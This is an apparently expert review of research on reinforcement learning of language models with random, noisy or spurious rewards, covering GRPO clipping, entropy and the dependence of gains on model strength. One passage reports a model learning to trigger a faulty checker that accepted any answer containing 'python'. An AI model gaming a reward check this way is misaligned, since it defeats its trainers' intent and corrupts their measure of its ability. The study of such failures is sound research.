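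The averaging assumes that a rollout's advantage is independent of its tokens' ratios. This is reasonable here because each rollout is used in only one of the eight gradient steps on its batch. When its ratios are computed, any earlier updates on that batch have used only other rollouts' coin flips. If a training run reused the same rollouts several times, tokens with positive advantages would tend to have higher ratios, and the formula would no longer be exact.

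### From a pull back to a drift

The formula describes a pull back toward the old policy, the model as it was when it generated the batch. The pull lowers the probability of tokens that have risen too far and raises it for those that have fallen too far. This alone doesn't favor common behaviors over rare ones. It also doesn't hold the model near its pretrained state, because the old policy changes with each batch.

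To explain why likely tokens should gain, Shao and colleagues compare two tokens with $\varepsilon=0.2$:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit of 1.02 never takes effect, and neither does the limit for any other token that starts above 0.833. The likely token can therefore receive only the upward correction, while the unlikely token receives a downward correction after gaining just 0.004. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already prefers. The 2025 paper on DAPO, an open reinforcement-learning system, had already made a similar argument about training with correct rewards. In Chen and colleagues' formula for the upper limit, a token can gain at most $\varepsilon$ times its old probability before the limit takes effect.

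The example doesn't settle whether clipping favors likely tokens overall, because clipping also pushes the unlikely token up at its lower limit, and that correction may be the larger one. The limits are also proportional to each token's probability, so a token that gained 20% in every batch would go from 0.02 to 0.50 in 18 batches, and the main runs lasted 300.

A rough calculation, which is not in the preprint, suggests that the downward correction is larger. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose noise is equally likely to raise or lower the unlikely token's logit. The token reaches its upper limit after an increase of 0.19 but reaches its lower limit only after a decrease of 0.23. The correction is also about 1.5 times as strong at the upper limit, because the same change in logit changes the probability more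 there. On average, clipping then lowers the unlikely token's probability, and most of the lost probability goes to more likely tokens.

The likely token rarely reaches the clip, since its logit would have to fall by almost 1 for its probability to drop from 0.85 to 0.68. So if there is a drift toward likely tokens, it probably comes from the clip holding back unlikely ones. Lambert makes a related point in Interconnects, that the ratio changes more for tokens with lower probability.

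### The effect on entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the same drift through policy entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. They separate the effects of the two limits. One version of their result for random rewards gives the change in entropy at a position in the text after a small update:

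$$\Delta H\approx c\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}(S_{\text{low}}-H)-p_{\text{high}}(S_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, and $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that the model picks a token that has fallen below the lower limit. $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprise of such tokens, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The terms marked "high" are the same quantities for tokens that have risen above the upper limit. The entropy $H$ is the average surprise over all tokens.

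If the tokens past the limits are less likely than average, both differences are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. For example, if the next token has three possible values with probabilities 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.48 and the surprise of the least likely token is 3.9. Pretrained language models usually have lopsided distributions like this one, and Park and colleagues show that the signs of the differences depend on this lopsidedness.

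Because the two limits have opposite effects, the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger when both are set to 20%. Park and colleagues report that a move toward lower entropy consistently drives random-reward training across a broad set of model families, which supports the idea of a drift. However, their theory predicts entropy rather than accuracy, and it gives every context its own adjustable parameters, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all contexts.

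### Changing the coin

Shao and colleagues first checked whether the gains depended on a reward probability of 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. With a probability of 0, every advantage is zero, so the model did not change. In all the other runs, accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated at first, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. The speed of the rise varied with the probability.

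The run at 0.001 is the most surprising. A group of 16 rollouts produces a gradient only if its rewards differ, and at this probability the chance of that is

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

A batch has 64 groups, so on average about one of them contributes to the update. In that group, one response typically has an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen have −0.26 each, so the model is in effect learning from one randomly chosen response per batch.

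This result fits the clipping explanation less well than it first appears to. Clipping can act on a group only if the weights have moved since the model sampled it. At a probability of 0.001, about 73% of batches contain no more than one group with a gradient. With plain gradient steps, the ratios in that group would all still equal 1, so clipping would have no effect. Most implementations, however, use AdamW, which carries part of earlier updates into later steps. The weights can therefore keep moving between gradients, which may allow clipping to act. The preprint doesn't report how often clipping occurred in this run. Its chart has only one curve for each probability, so luck could account for some of the gain.

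### Turning clipping off

A more direct test is to train on random rewards without clipping. Shao and colleagues did this either by deleting the clip term from the code or by taking only one gradient step on each batch, so that clipping never took effect.

| Setup | Gradient steps per batch | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8 | consistent gains across seeds; about 21 points in the main run |
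| Clip term deleted | 8 | no meaningful gain on average; large differences between seeds |
| Mini-batch enlarged to all 1,024 rollouts | 1 | stable, no clear gain |
| Batch reduced to 8 problems (128 rollouts) | 1 | stable, no clear gain |

In the main comparison, code-style reasoning became more common with clipping, and none of the other runs reproduced this over 650 steps.

The two stable results are weaker evidence than they look, because these runs made one gradient update per training step, while the standard run made eight. Their 650 steps included as many updates as about 81 steps of the standard run. The standard run's gain of 15.6 points at step 150 came after 1,200 updates. The comparison across seeds ran for 200 steps, which included as many updates as 25 steps of the standard run. Accuracy may have stayed flat partly because the models had received so little training.

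Deleting the clip term is the fairer test because it keeps all eight updates. Depending on the random seed, unclipped runs reached high accuracy, did not improve, or got worse. Shao and colleagues suspect that groups of 16 give noisy updates and that, without clipping to steady training, the noise sometimes reinforces a useful pattern by accident.

A single run can therefore show a large gain without clipping. Clipping seems to make gains more consistent across runs. This is still evidence for a bias, because a clip that only made training steadier would keep accuracy near its starting level. A researcher who tried a random reward with one seed and no clipping could easily draw the wrong conclusion, whether accuracy rose or fell.

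In the preprint, Shao and colleagues also tested the drift itself by tracking the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its training rollouts. With clipping, this average rose over 300 steps of random rewards, and without clipping it stayed roughly constant. The use of code followed the same pattern. The probability measurement is the most direct support for the conjecture because it shows how concentrated the model's choices became, but it doesn't establish that this concentration raised the accuracy. Chen and colleagues later derived a bound on the size of the clipping bias, and their own ablation gave the opposite result. In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* still described the clipping account as a conjecture.

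### Four algorithms and a two-armed bandit

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues kept the random rewards and changed the training algorithm. If the gains come from a quirk of GRPO, they should disappear with an algorithm that follows the true gradient. They compared two such algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, with PPO and GRPO, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the MATH dataset.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) takes each rollout's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1, the first rollout gets $1-\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the second gets $0-\tfrac{2}{3}=-\tfrac{2}{3}$. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation or clip, and its average gradient under random rewards is exactly zero.

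REBEL takes pairs of responses to a problem and uses regression to adjust the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards. When the rewards are random, this difference averages zero regardless of what the responses contain, so the best fit leaves the model unchanged.

With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL. Both algorithms could train the model, since they improved it when the rewards were correct. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, and the direction depended on the seed. One GRPO run improved the model and another made it worse.

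Oertell and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalization. Clipping is the more likely cause. Under random rewards, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero, so normalization can change the size of the updates but can't give them a direction. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because GRPO differs from RLOO in both clipping and normalization.

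The clipping explanation does not easily account for the dependence on the seed. If clipping strengthens the habits that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already has, and those habits are accurate, it should help this model with every seed. Shao and colleagues did report consistent gains with clipping. The two teams may have used different settings, or random drift may sometimes be larger than the bias from clipping. Either way, the finding that random rewards improve this model is less reliable than the 21-point gain suggests.

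Oertell and colleagues then tested a problem without language, the two-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a payoff. Both arms had the same average payoff, so there was nothing to learn. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, showed no preference, but GRPO developed a bias toward whichever arm the starting policy favored.

This result is good evidence that the algorithm can favor likely choices, because a bandit has no memorized answers, code or sensitive prompts. It also agrees with the rough calculation above. Suppose the starting policy picks one arm with probability 0.85 and the other with 0.15. The clipping limits for the less likely arm are 0.12 and 0.18, so clipping starts to act when the more likely arm falls to 0.82 or rises to 0.88. Falling to 0.82 takes a smaller change in logit than rising to 0.88, and the correction there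 is about 1.4 times as strong. Clipping therefore helps the more likely arm more than it hinders it. But a bandit with two arms is far simpler than a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### When likely behavior is accurate

A preference for likely behavior doesn't raise accuracy by itself. If a model answers 15 to a question in 60% of its attempts and 12 in the rest, giving the more common answer more often makes it more accurate when the correct answer is 15 and less accurate when it is 12. The same applies to styles of reasoning. Shao and colleagues argue that the clipping bias affects every model but helps only those whose most common behaviors correlate with correct answers.

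This would explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, since it wrote code in 65% of its answers and those answers tended to be more accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote code in only 53.6% of its answers. The shift toward a model's most common approach should be weaker when that approach has only a slight majority, which may be one reason the smaller model took longer to improve.

The Llama models and OLMo2-7B did not habitually answer with code, so clipping had no such habit to strengthen. OLMo2-7B-SFT already used code in 98% of its answers, and a rise to 100% would change its score by less than half a point if its accuracy with code stayed the same. Under the same assumption, a rise to 100% would lower Qwen2.5-7B's score by less than two points. The explanation therefore predicts almost no change from code for these models, and random rewards did not clearly improve any of them. But we would expect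 the same results if clipping had no effect at all, so they support the explanation only weakly.

The explanation is also hard to test beyond code. Every model, including Llama, has dominant habits, and the preprint measures the accuracy of only one habit. If researchers wait until a model improves to decide that its habit was useful, the explanation can fit any result. It would be more convincing if they measured the accuracy of each model's most common behavior before training and used that to predict which models would improve.

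The MATH-500 test raises another difficulty, because the models always answered with the most probable token. If training only made the most probable token in each context even more probable, the model would give the same answers and get the same score. But by step 150 of the random run, the model had switched from plain language to code on 142 of the 500 problems, so training had changed which tokens were most probable.

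Clipping could still have contributed if training on one problem changed how the model answered others. The model uses the same weights for all problems, so an update that favors Python where it is already common might also make Python more likely elsewhere, until it becomes the most likely approach there too. This is plausible because the model started out writing code on about two thirds of the test. The derivation doesn't cover this effect, and neither does Park and colleagues' analysis, in which an update in one context doesn't affect any other.

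In Interconnects, Lambert takes the clipping result as a warning that a buggy checker can turn part of an ordinary reward into noise, and that training will then push the model toward whatever the implementation happens to favor. He adds that random rewards helped Qwen only because its existing mathematical habits led to strong performance, and that a base model with more random behavior wouldn't benefit.

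## Replications on other models and tasks from August 2025

Lambert attributed Qwen's gains from random rewards to mathematical habits that already led to strong performance. If he is right, a model's ability at a task before training should predict whether spurious rewards will help. In August 2025, a team from Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested this in *Mirage or Method?* by training a Qwen model and a Llama model on math problems and logic puzzles. They concluded that random rewards, wrong labels and training on a single example work only on tasks the model is already good at, while correct rewards also work on tasks where it is weak.

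### Strength measured before training

The team measured strength by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives $c$ correct answers in $n$ attempts at a problem, the estimate for that problem is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. A model that succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts has a single-attempt accuracy of 12.5%, but its pass@8 is 77%. Pass@k can therefore reveal ability that a single attempt usually misses.

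The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, the team trained them on DeepScaleR and tested them on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. For logic, it trained them on synthetic puzzles from the SynLogic collection and tested them on other SynLogic puzzles, two general reasoning tests (BBH and BBEH), and the five parts of KOR-Bench, whose puzzles are meant to depend little on prior knowledge.

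The team used the pass@k results to class Qwen as strong on all three math tests and both models as strong on two parts of KOR-Bench, Operation and Counterfactual. It classed every other combination of model and task as weak, including Llama on math. The table gives percent accuracy for some of the combinations, before training and after 300 steps with each reward.

| Model and test | Class | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect label | Format |
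|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
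| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | weak | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

Qwen is well matched to MATH-500, where spurious rewards raised its score by 14.5 to 16.7 points, about half the gain from correct rewards. On the Logic part of KOR-Bench, where Qwen is weak, correct rewards added 38.4 points and every spurious reward lowered the score slightly. The failure of spurious rewards with Llama on MATH-500 is less informative, because even correct rewards added only 6.1 points.

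Random rewards raised the score in all seven strong combinations of model and test and in three of the fifteen weak ones. Two of those three gains were about a point or less. The third was 8.7 points for Qwen on SynLogic, an exception to the paper's claim that spurious rewards consistently fail in weak settings. Incorrect labels fit the distinction between strong and weak settings less well than random rewards did, since they lowered both models' scores on Counterfactual, where both counted as strong.

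The random-reward gain on MATH-500 is surprising because Shao and colleagues found no clear improvement from random rewards on the same Qwen model. Clipping doesn't readily explain the difference. The new runs used DAPO with an upper clip limit of 28% instead of 20% and took two gradient steps per batch instead of eight, so clipping should have had less effect. They also used twice the learning rate.

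A change of style doesn't explain the gain either. After training with random rewards, Qwen wrote code in 94.2% of its MATH-500 answers, up from 89.1%, although this model had been less accurate when it wrote code in the original experiment. The low baseline may explain more of the gain, since the final score of 57.5% is still below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the untrained model.

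### Strength without memorized problems

Qwen is strong on MATH-500 and has also memorized some of it, so its gains on that test could come from either ability or memorization. The team therefore applied the Fudan team's completion test to the logic puzzles. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any Operation or Counterfactual puzzle exactly, yet random rewards raised the Operation score by 26.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 points for Llama.

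These results suggest that contamination isn't necessary for gains from spurious rewards, but they don't show how much it contributes to the gains on MATH-500. Measuring that would require problems that a model has memorized but is otherwise bad at, and none of the 22 combinations includes such problems. The completion test also detects only exact wording, so it would miss earlier training on similar puzzles.

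Another experiment in the paper casts doubt on the Operation scores. The team trained Qwen on a single logic puzzle, chosen with Wang and colleagues' method. Qwen never solved the puzzle during training, so every reward and every advantage was 0. Its entropy and response length hardly changed. The paper still reports that Qwen's Operation score rose from 27.2% to 69.2% in this run, a larger gain than random rewards produced.

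A constant reward can't have caused that rise. The paper doesn't explain the increase, which may come from how the team measured the scores, including the low starting score. Until someone resolves this, Llama's smaller gain may be the safer evidence that spurious rewards can work without memorized problems.

Training on a single example otherwise showed the same split between strong and weak models. Training on one selected math problem raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to 65.2%, while Llama's fell slightly to 30.3%. One arbitrarily chosen problem raised Qwen's score to 58.7%, and two raised it to 63.0%.

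### Does "already strong" predict anything?

The team measured pass@k before training, so its explanation isn't circular, and the same measurement could be used to predict whether random rewards will help a new model. But the paper gives no cutoff between strong and weak and doesn't test its classification on further models. Single-attempt accuracy would have sorted the cases wrongly, because Qwen counted as weak on BBH, where it started at 45.2%, and as strong on Counterfactual, where it started at 17.2%.

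A model's strength doesn't fully predict its gains, either. Llama started at 86.4% on Counterfactual and gained only 0.8 points from random rewards because it had little room to improve. A better predictor might be the gap between a model's success rate over several attempts and its success rate in one. Measuring this gap would be useful, but the prediction nearly restates the definition of amplification, which can make a model solve a problem more often only if the model already solves it sometimes. The gap indicates where spurious rewards could help, but doesn't explain how random rewards would close it.

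Results from majority voting make the classification even less clear. Llama and MATH-500 counted as a weak pair, but test-time training on majority-vote labels raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 8.7 points, more than correct rewards did. The same method added nothing to Llama's SynLogic score and 0.3 points to Qwen's.

The clearest evidence of reward-directed learning comes from SynLogic puzzles, which were unfamiliar to Qwen. When the team trained the model only on its correct responses, its score rose from 1.5% to 24.8%. Training only on penalties for wrong responses left it at 1.5%. On MATH-500 the two methods worked almost equally well, with scores of 70.3% and 68.7%. Penalizing certain mistakes may be enough when a model can already solve a problem, but a model that rarely solves it needs rewards for the attempts that succeed.

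### A coin flip as a test for leaked problems

Developers have also used random rewards to check their own data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of models with public training data, describes one such check. The Olmo team assembled about 13,300 math problems for reinforcement learning, removed any that overlapped with its pretraining data or its tests, and trained the base model on this set with coin-flip rewards. The team reasoned that if the model had seen the test problems in pretraining, random rewards should bring out the memorized solutions and raise its scores. The report presents the check as verification that the tests were clean.

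However, random rewards don't reliably detect contamination. A gain may have another cause, as Llama's gain on Operation suggests. A flat score doesn't rule out a leak either, since Qwen2.5-7B can complete about a fifth of MATH-500 from partial problems but did not clearly improve with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The public training data is a more direct safeguard because anyone can search it for the test problems.

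### From one checkpoint to the next

*Probe with Participation Trophies* compares versions of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved during pretraining. These versions have the same architecture and size and differ only in the amount and kind of training data, whereas comparisons between Qwen and Llama leave many other differences uncontrolled. The test uses newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model is less likely to recall the answers.

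After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct and random rewards each produced average gains of only about half a point. Near the end of the main pretraining phase, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. Correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. The developers then began mid-training, which used a curated and more task-focused mixture of data. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the starting score was 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

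Four of the eight runs account for most of that average gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect also varied across twelve checkpoints in mid-training, where the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

The paper's charts emphasize the best run at each checkpoint, and the rise to 68.5% with random-token prompts came from the best of 32 runs. Choosing the best run requires the correct answers, which the coin-flip rewards did not use. The averages are a fairer measure of the effect of a random reward, and by that measure it does not reliably improve OLMo 2.

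The experiments on other tasks and models were similarly mixed:

| Model and task | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, Python programming | gains from mid-training onwards | gains from mid-training onwards |
| OLMo 2, questions about invented facts | 97.5% at 462 billion tokens | larger gains at later checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 7B, arithmetic | effective earlier than random rewards | large gains late in mid-training |
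| SmolLM2-1.7B, arithmetic | substantial gains | weak at every checkpoint tested |

Olmo 3 can improve with random rewards on newly generated problems, which further weakens the case for using random rewards to detect whether test problems leaked into training data. The null result for SmolLM2 is informative because the model could learn from correct rewards in the same setup.

This study also shows that a model's accuracy before reinforcement learning is a poor measure of how much it will improve. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

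There is less evidence on newer Qwen models. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with incorrect labels and report substantial gains across six benchmarks, while scores for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 stayed low. They take this as initial evidence of contamination, but they also find signs that Qwen3-8B relies less on memorized answers. Qwen3-8B started with much higher scores than the other two models, which would also explain the pattern.

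The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. According to the summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Clay and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on math problems. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. A clipping effect that doesn't depend on the content of the prompts can't easily explain this difference.

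It is unknown whether these findings extend to models that use tools. *Checking the Checkers* found audits of the checkers for such systems, but no studies of how their errors affect training. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 used a Qwen model.

### When only some of the rewards are wrong

A checker that makes mistakes may still provide useful information, unlike a coin flip. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability $p$ and rejects a right answer with probability $q$. The review summarizes the remaining signal as

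$$J=1-p-q$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a fair coin, which accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all right ones. If a checker gives the wrong reward 40% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike, $J$ is 0.2. In a large group where half the responses are right, a right response then has an expected advantage of about +0.2, compared with +1 under a perfect checker. Training still favours correct answers, though more weakly, and the errors tend to cancel over many problems.

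*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning abruptly fails or reverses at some level of noise. According to the review, the paper's theory puts that threshold at $J=0$, which implies that coin-flip rewards should produce only drift in no consistent direction. The review also reports that the paper's code-generation experiments agree with this threshold. At $J=0.3$, models scored 16.0 when the noise mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise.

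The review also reports results from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a set share of questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the model didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

The starting score of 4.82% makes the noisy reward look better than it was. Measured from the standardized baseline of 64.6%, the noisy run gained about 7 points and the clean run about 11, so the noise reduced the improvement by roughly a third, rather than by the twentieth calculated from the lower starting score. This comparison is rough because the test setups differ, but it shows that the baseline problem also affects claims about tolerance to noise.

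Wrong labels that resemble a model's own mistakes are a harder test than random flips. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most results stayed close to those from training on correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but their performance on graph problems deteriorated once half were wrong. Llama's performance in mathematics and science also deteriorated once half were wrong. Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones, and the paper describes this as a sign of memorization.

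*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion, partly because it compares noisy training with clean training rather than with the untrained model. According to the review, wrong labels lowered the average score on five math tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The models trained on wrong labels also had lower pass@k than the base model for every k above 1, so single-attempt accuracy understated the damage. With half the labels wrong, five modified algorithms did no better than plain GRPO, and accuracy on AIME showed signs of collapse after 400 steps.

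The review adds that 16.4% of the "wrong" labels this study first constructed were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form of the answer. Experiments that don't check that their wrong labels are actually wrong may therefore overstate how well models tolerate them.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model can produce from those it can't. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' single-problem experiment, where a plausible wrong label and an absurd one had different effects. The paper also finds that accuracy on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems improves at a similar rate early in training and diverges later. Short runs, such as the 300-step runs in many of these experiments, may therefore end before much of the harm from wrong labels appears.

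Some reward errors are worse than random ones because the model can learn to trigger them. The review describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) on arithmetic tasks, with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Shao and colleagues had rewarded the same word and raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores, because writing Python correlated with solving the problem on MATH-500.

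## The December 2025 challenge: entropy and model strength

*Mirage or Method?* links random-reward gains to a model's initial ability but does not explain how a coin flip could turn that ability into a higher score. Shao and colleagues had proposed GRPO's clip term as the mechanism. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated Shao's clipping experiment and got the opposite result. They argue that clipping makes a model more certain of its choices without supplying a useful learning signal, and that random rewards are more likely to help models that are already strong on the problems. Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

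### The same ablation with the opposite result

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems with rewards assigned by a fair coin flip. They kept the original group size of 16, clip limit of 0.2 and learning rate, and used no drift penalty. They ran several trials with clipping and several without. Accuracy on MATH-500 declined in some runs with clipping and often rose in runs without it. Shao and colleagues had found consistent gains with clipping and no meaningful average gain without it.

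Experiments with tighter clip limits did not support the clipping explanation. In six runs with a limit of 0.15 and six with 0.1, some models failed to improve, and the rest ended near 70%, about where the original random-reward run ended. A tighter limit clips more tokens, so if clipping caused the gains, we would expect them to be larger or more reliable. Instead, the successful runs mostly became more alike. Reducing the group size to eight let most runs improve but made training less stable.

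Clipping was also rare, affecting at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs and about 0.1% on average, or four tokens in a response of 4,096. Across GRPO training, it usually affects less than 1% of tokens.

### Is rare clipping too weak to matter?

Chen and colleagues also compare the size of the clipping correction with the size of the objective it corrects. For a response of $L$ tokens with advantage $A$, the unclipped objective adds up to $N=\sum_t\rho_tA$. If the advantage is positive, clipping replaces each ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$, which changes the total by a correction $C$. For the settings of their runs, their theorem amounts to

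$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N|}{\mathbb{E}|C|}\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}|A|\;e^{-\eta^2/8\pi_{\min}^2}}{M\left(\sqrt{2pR\,\phi(R)/L}+(R-1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{p}\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tokens above the upper limit, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest token probability allowed in the theory. The largest ratio an update can produce is $R=e^{\eta/\pi_{\min}}$, $\phi(R)=R\ln R-R+1$, and $M$ is the largest possible advantage, which is 3.75 for groups of 16. With $p=0.001$, $L=4{,}096$ and $\pi_{\min}=10^{-6}$, the numerator is about 0.94 and the denominator about 0.055. The unclipped term is then at least 17 times the correction, and Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

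This conclusion has three problems that the paper doesn't discuss. First, the figure of 17 depends heavily on $\pi_{\min}$. In a later calculation for the same kind of run, Chen and colleagues set $\pi_{\min}$ to $10^{-7}$. With that value, $R$ rises from 1.65 to 148 and the bound falls to about 0.002, which no longer shows that the correction is small.

$N$ also does not measure how strongly an update changes the model. If no token's probability has changed since sampling, every ratio is 1 and $N$ equals $L$ times $A$, regardless of which way the weights are about to move. The gradient determines that movement, and the theorem does not compare gradients.

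Even if the ratio of 17 were correct, it would not settle the question, because a consistent push accumulates faster than noise. Suppose each update combines random noise of typical size 17 with a push of size 1 in a fixed direction. After $n$ updates, the noise adds up to about $17\sqrt{n}$ and the push to $n$. They are equal after 289 updates, or about 36 steps of the original experiment, which made eight updates per step. After 300 steps, the push is almost three times as large as the noise. But 17 is only a lower bound, so the theorem also allows a ratio of 1,000, in which case the noise would still be about 20 times as large as the push after 300 steps.

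### How clipping changes entropy

The entropy of the same models is better evidence that rare clipping can have a cumulative effect. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its policy entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

The rise may seem odd, because without clipping a coin flip has no average effect on the gradient. Chen and colleagues explain it with a policy that chooses between two arms and picks one of them with probability $\beta$. After a small unclipped update of size $\eta$, the expected change in entropy is approximately

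$$\Delta H\approx-c\,\eta^2\left[1+(1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right]$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The bracket is positive when $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824 and negative outside that range. So entropy tends to fall if the likelier arm has a probability below 0.824, and to rise if it is above.

A worked example shows why. Suppose luck moves the first arm's logit up or down by 1, with equal probability:

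| Starting probability | Starting entropy | Entropy if the logit rises | Entropy if the logit falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.166 | 0.542 | 0.354 |

Any update to a policy that is evenly split makes it more certain. If the probability starts at 0.90, a lucky update raises it only to 0.96, while an unlucky one lowers it to 0.77, so the unlucky update adds more entropy than the lucky one removes.

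Language models are often more lopsided than this. Park and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions. Chen and colleagues applied the general version of their formula to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. The formula predicted rising entropy for 358 of the questions, consistent with the unclipped runs. It covers a single update and treats the policy as making one choice, so it explains the direction of the change in entropy better than its size.

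Clipping adds a term to the calculation. For settings like those of their runs, Chen and colleagues estimate that upper clipping contributes about $-2.0\times10^{-7}$ to the entropy change per update, while the other terms contribute at most about $+0.5\times10^{-7}$. By this estimate, clipping affects entropy more than the other terms do, even though it affects only one token in a thousand, so it is hard to dismiss on the grounds that it is rare. Their stronger argument is that the change in entropy did not reliably improve accuracy.

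### Lower entropy without higher accuracy

Earlier work had suggested that lower entropy would improve performance. Cui and colleagues (2025) modeled accuracy across many training runs as $-a\,e^{H}+b$, where $H$ is entropy and $a$ is positive, so accuracy rises as entropy falls. Several papers in the baseline audit had also reported gains from training models to be more confident.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved in some clipped runs as entropy fell and in many unclipped runs as entropy rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, clipping again lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated and showed no meaningful gain after 20 passes through the data. In unclipped runs on the same problems, entropy rose and results were mixed.

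These results make sense if lower entropy only makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps only when those answers tend to be correct.

Park and colleagues found that training on random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. In the original experiments, however, random rewards clearly improved only Qwen2.5-Math, so falling entropy is not enough to raise accuracy. Park and colleagues still describe falling entropy as the consistent driver of random-reward training. This fairly describes how the policy changes, but it doesn't explain why one model's score rises by 21 points and another's doesn't.

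### Stronger models and harder problems

Chen and colleagues propose that the missing factor is how strong the model is relative to the problems. They tested two stronger models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on solutions written by its reasoning model R1. QwQ-32B is a larger reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both could write up to 8,192 tokens per response. The main results with random rewards were as follows:

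| Model | Training problems | Clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | yes | some runs reached about 70%, others declined |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | no | often improved |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | past AIME | yes | no meaningful gain |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | yes | no gain comparable to the 7B model's |
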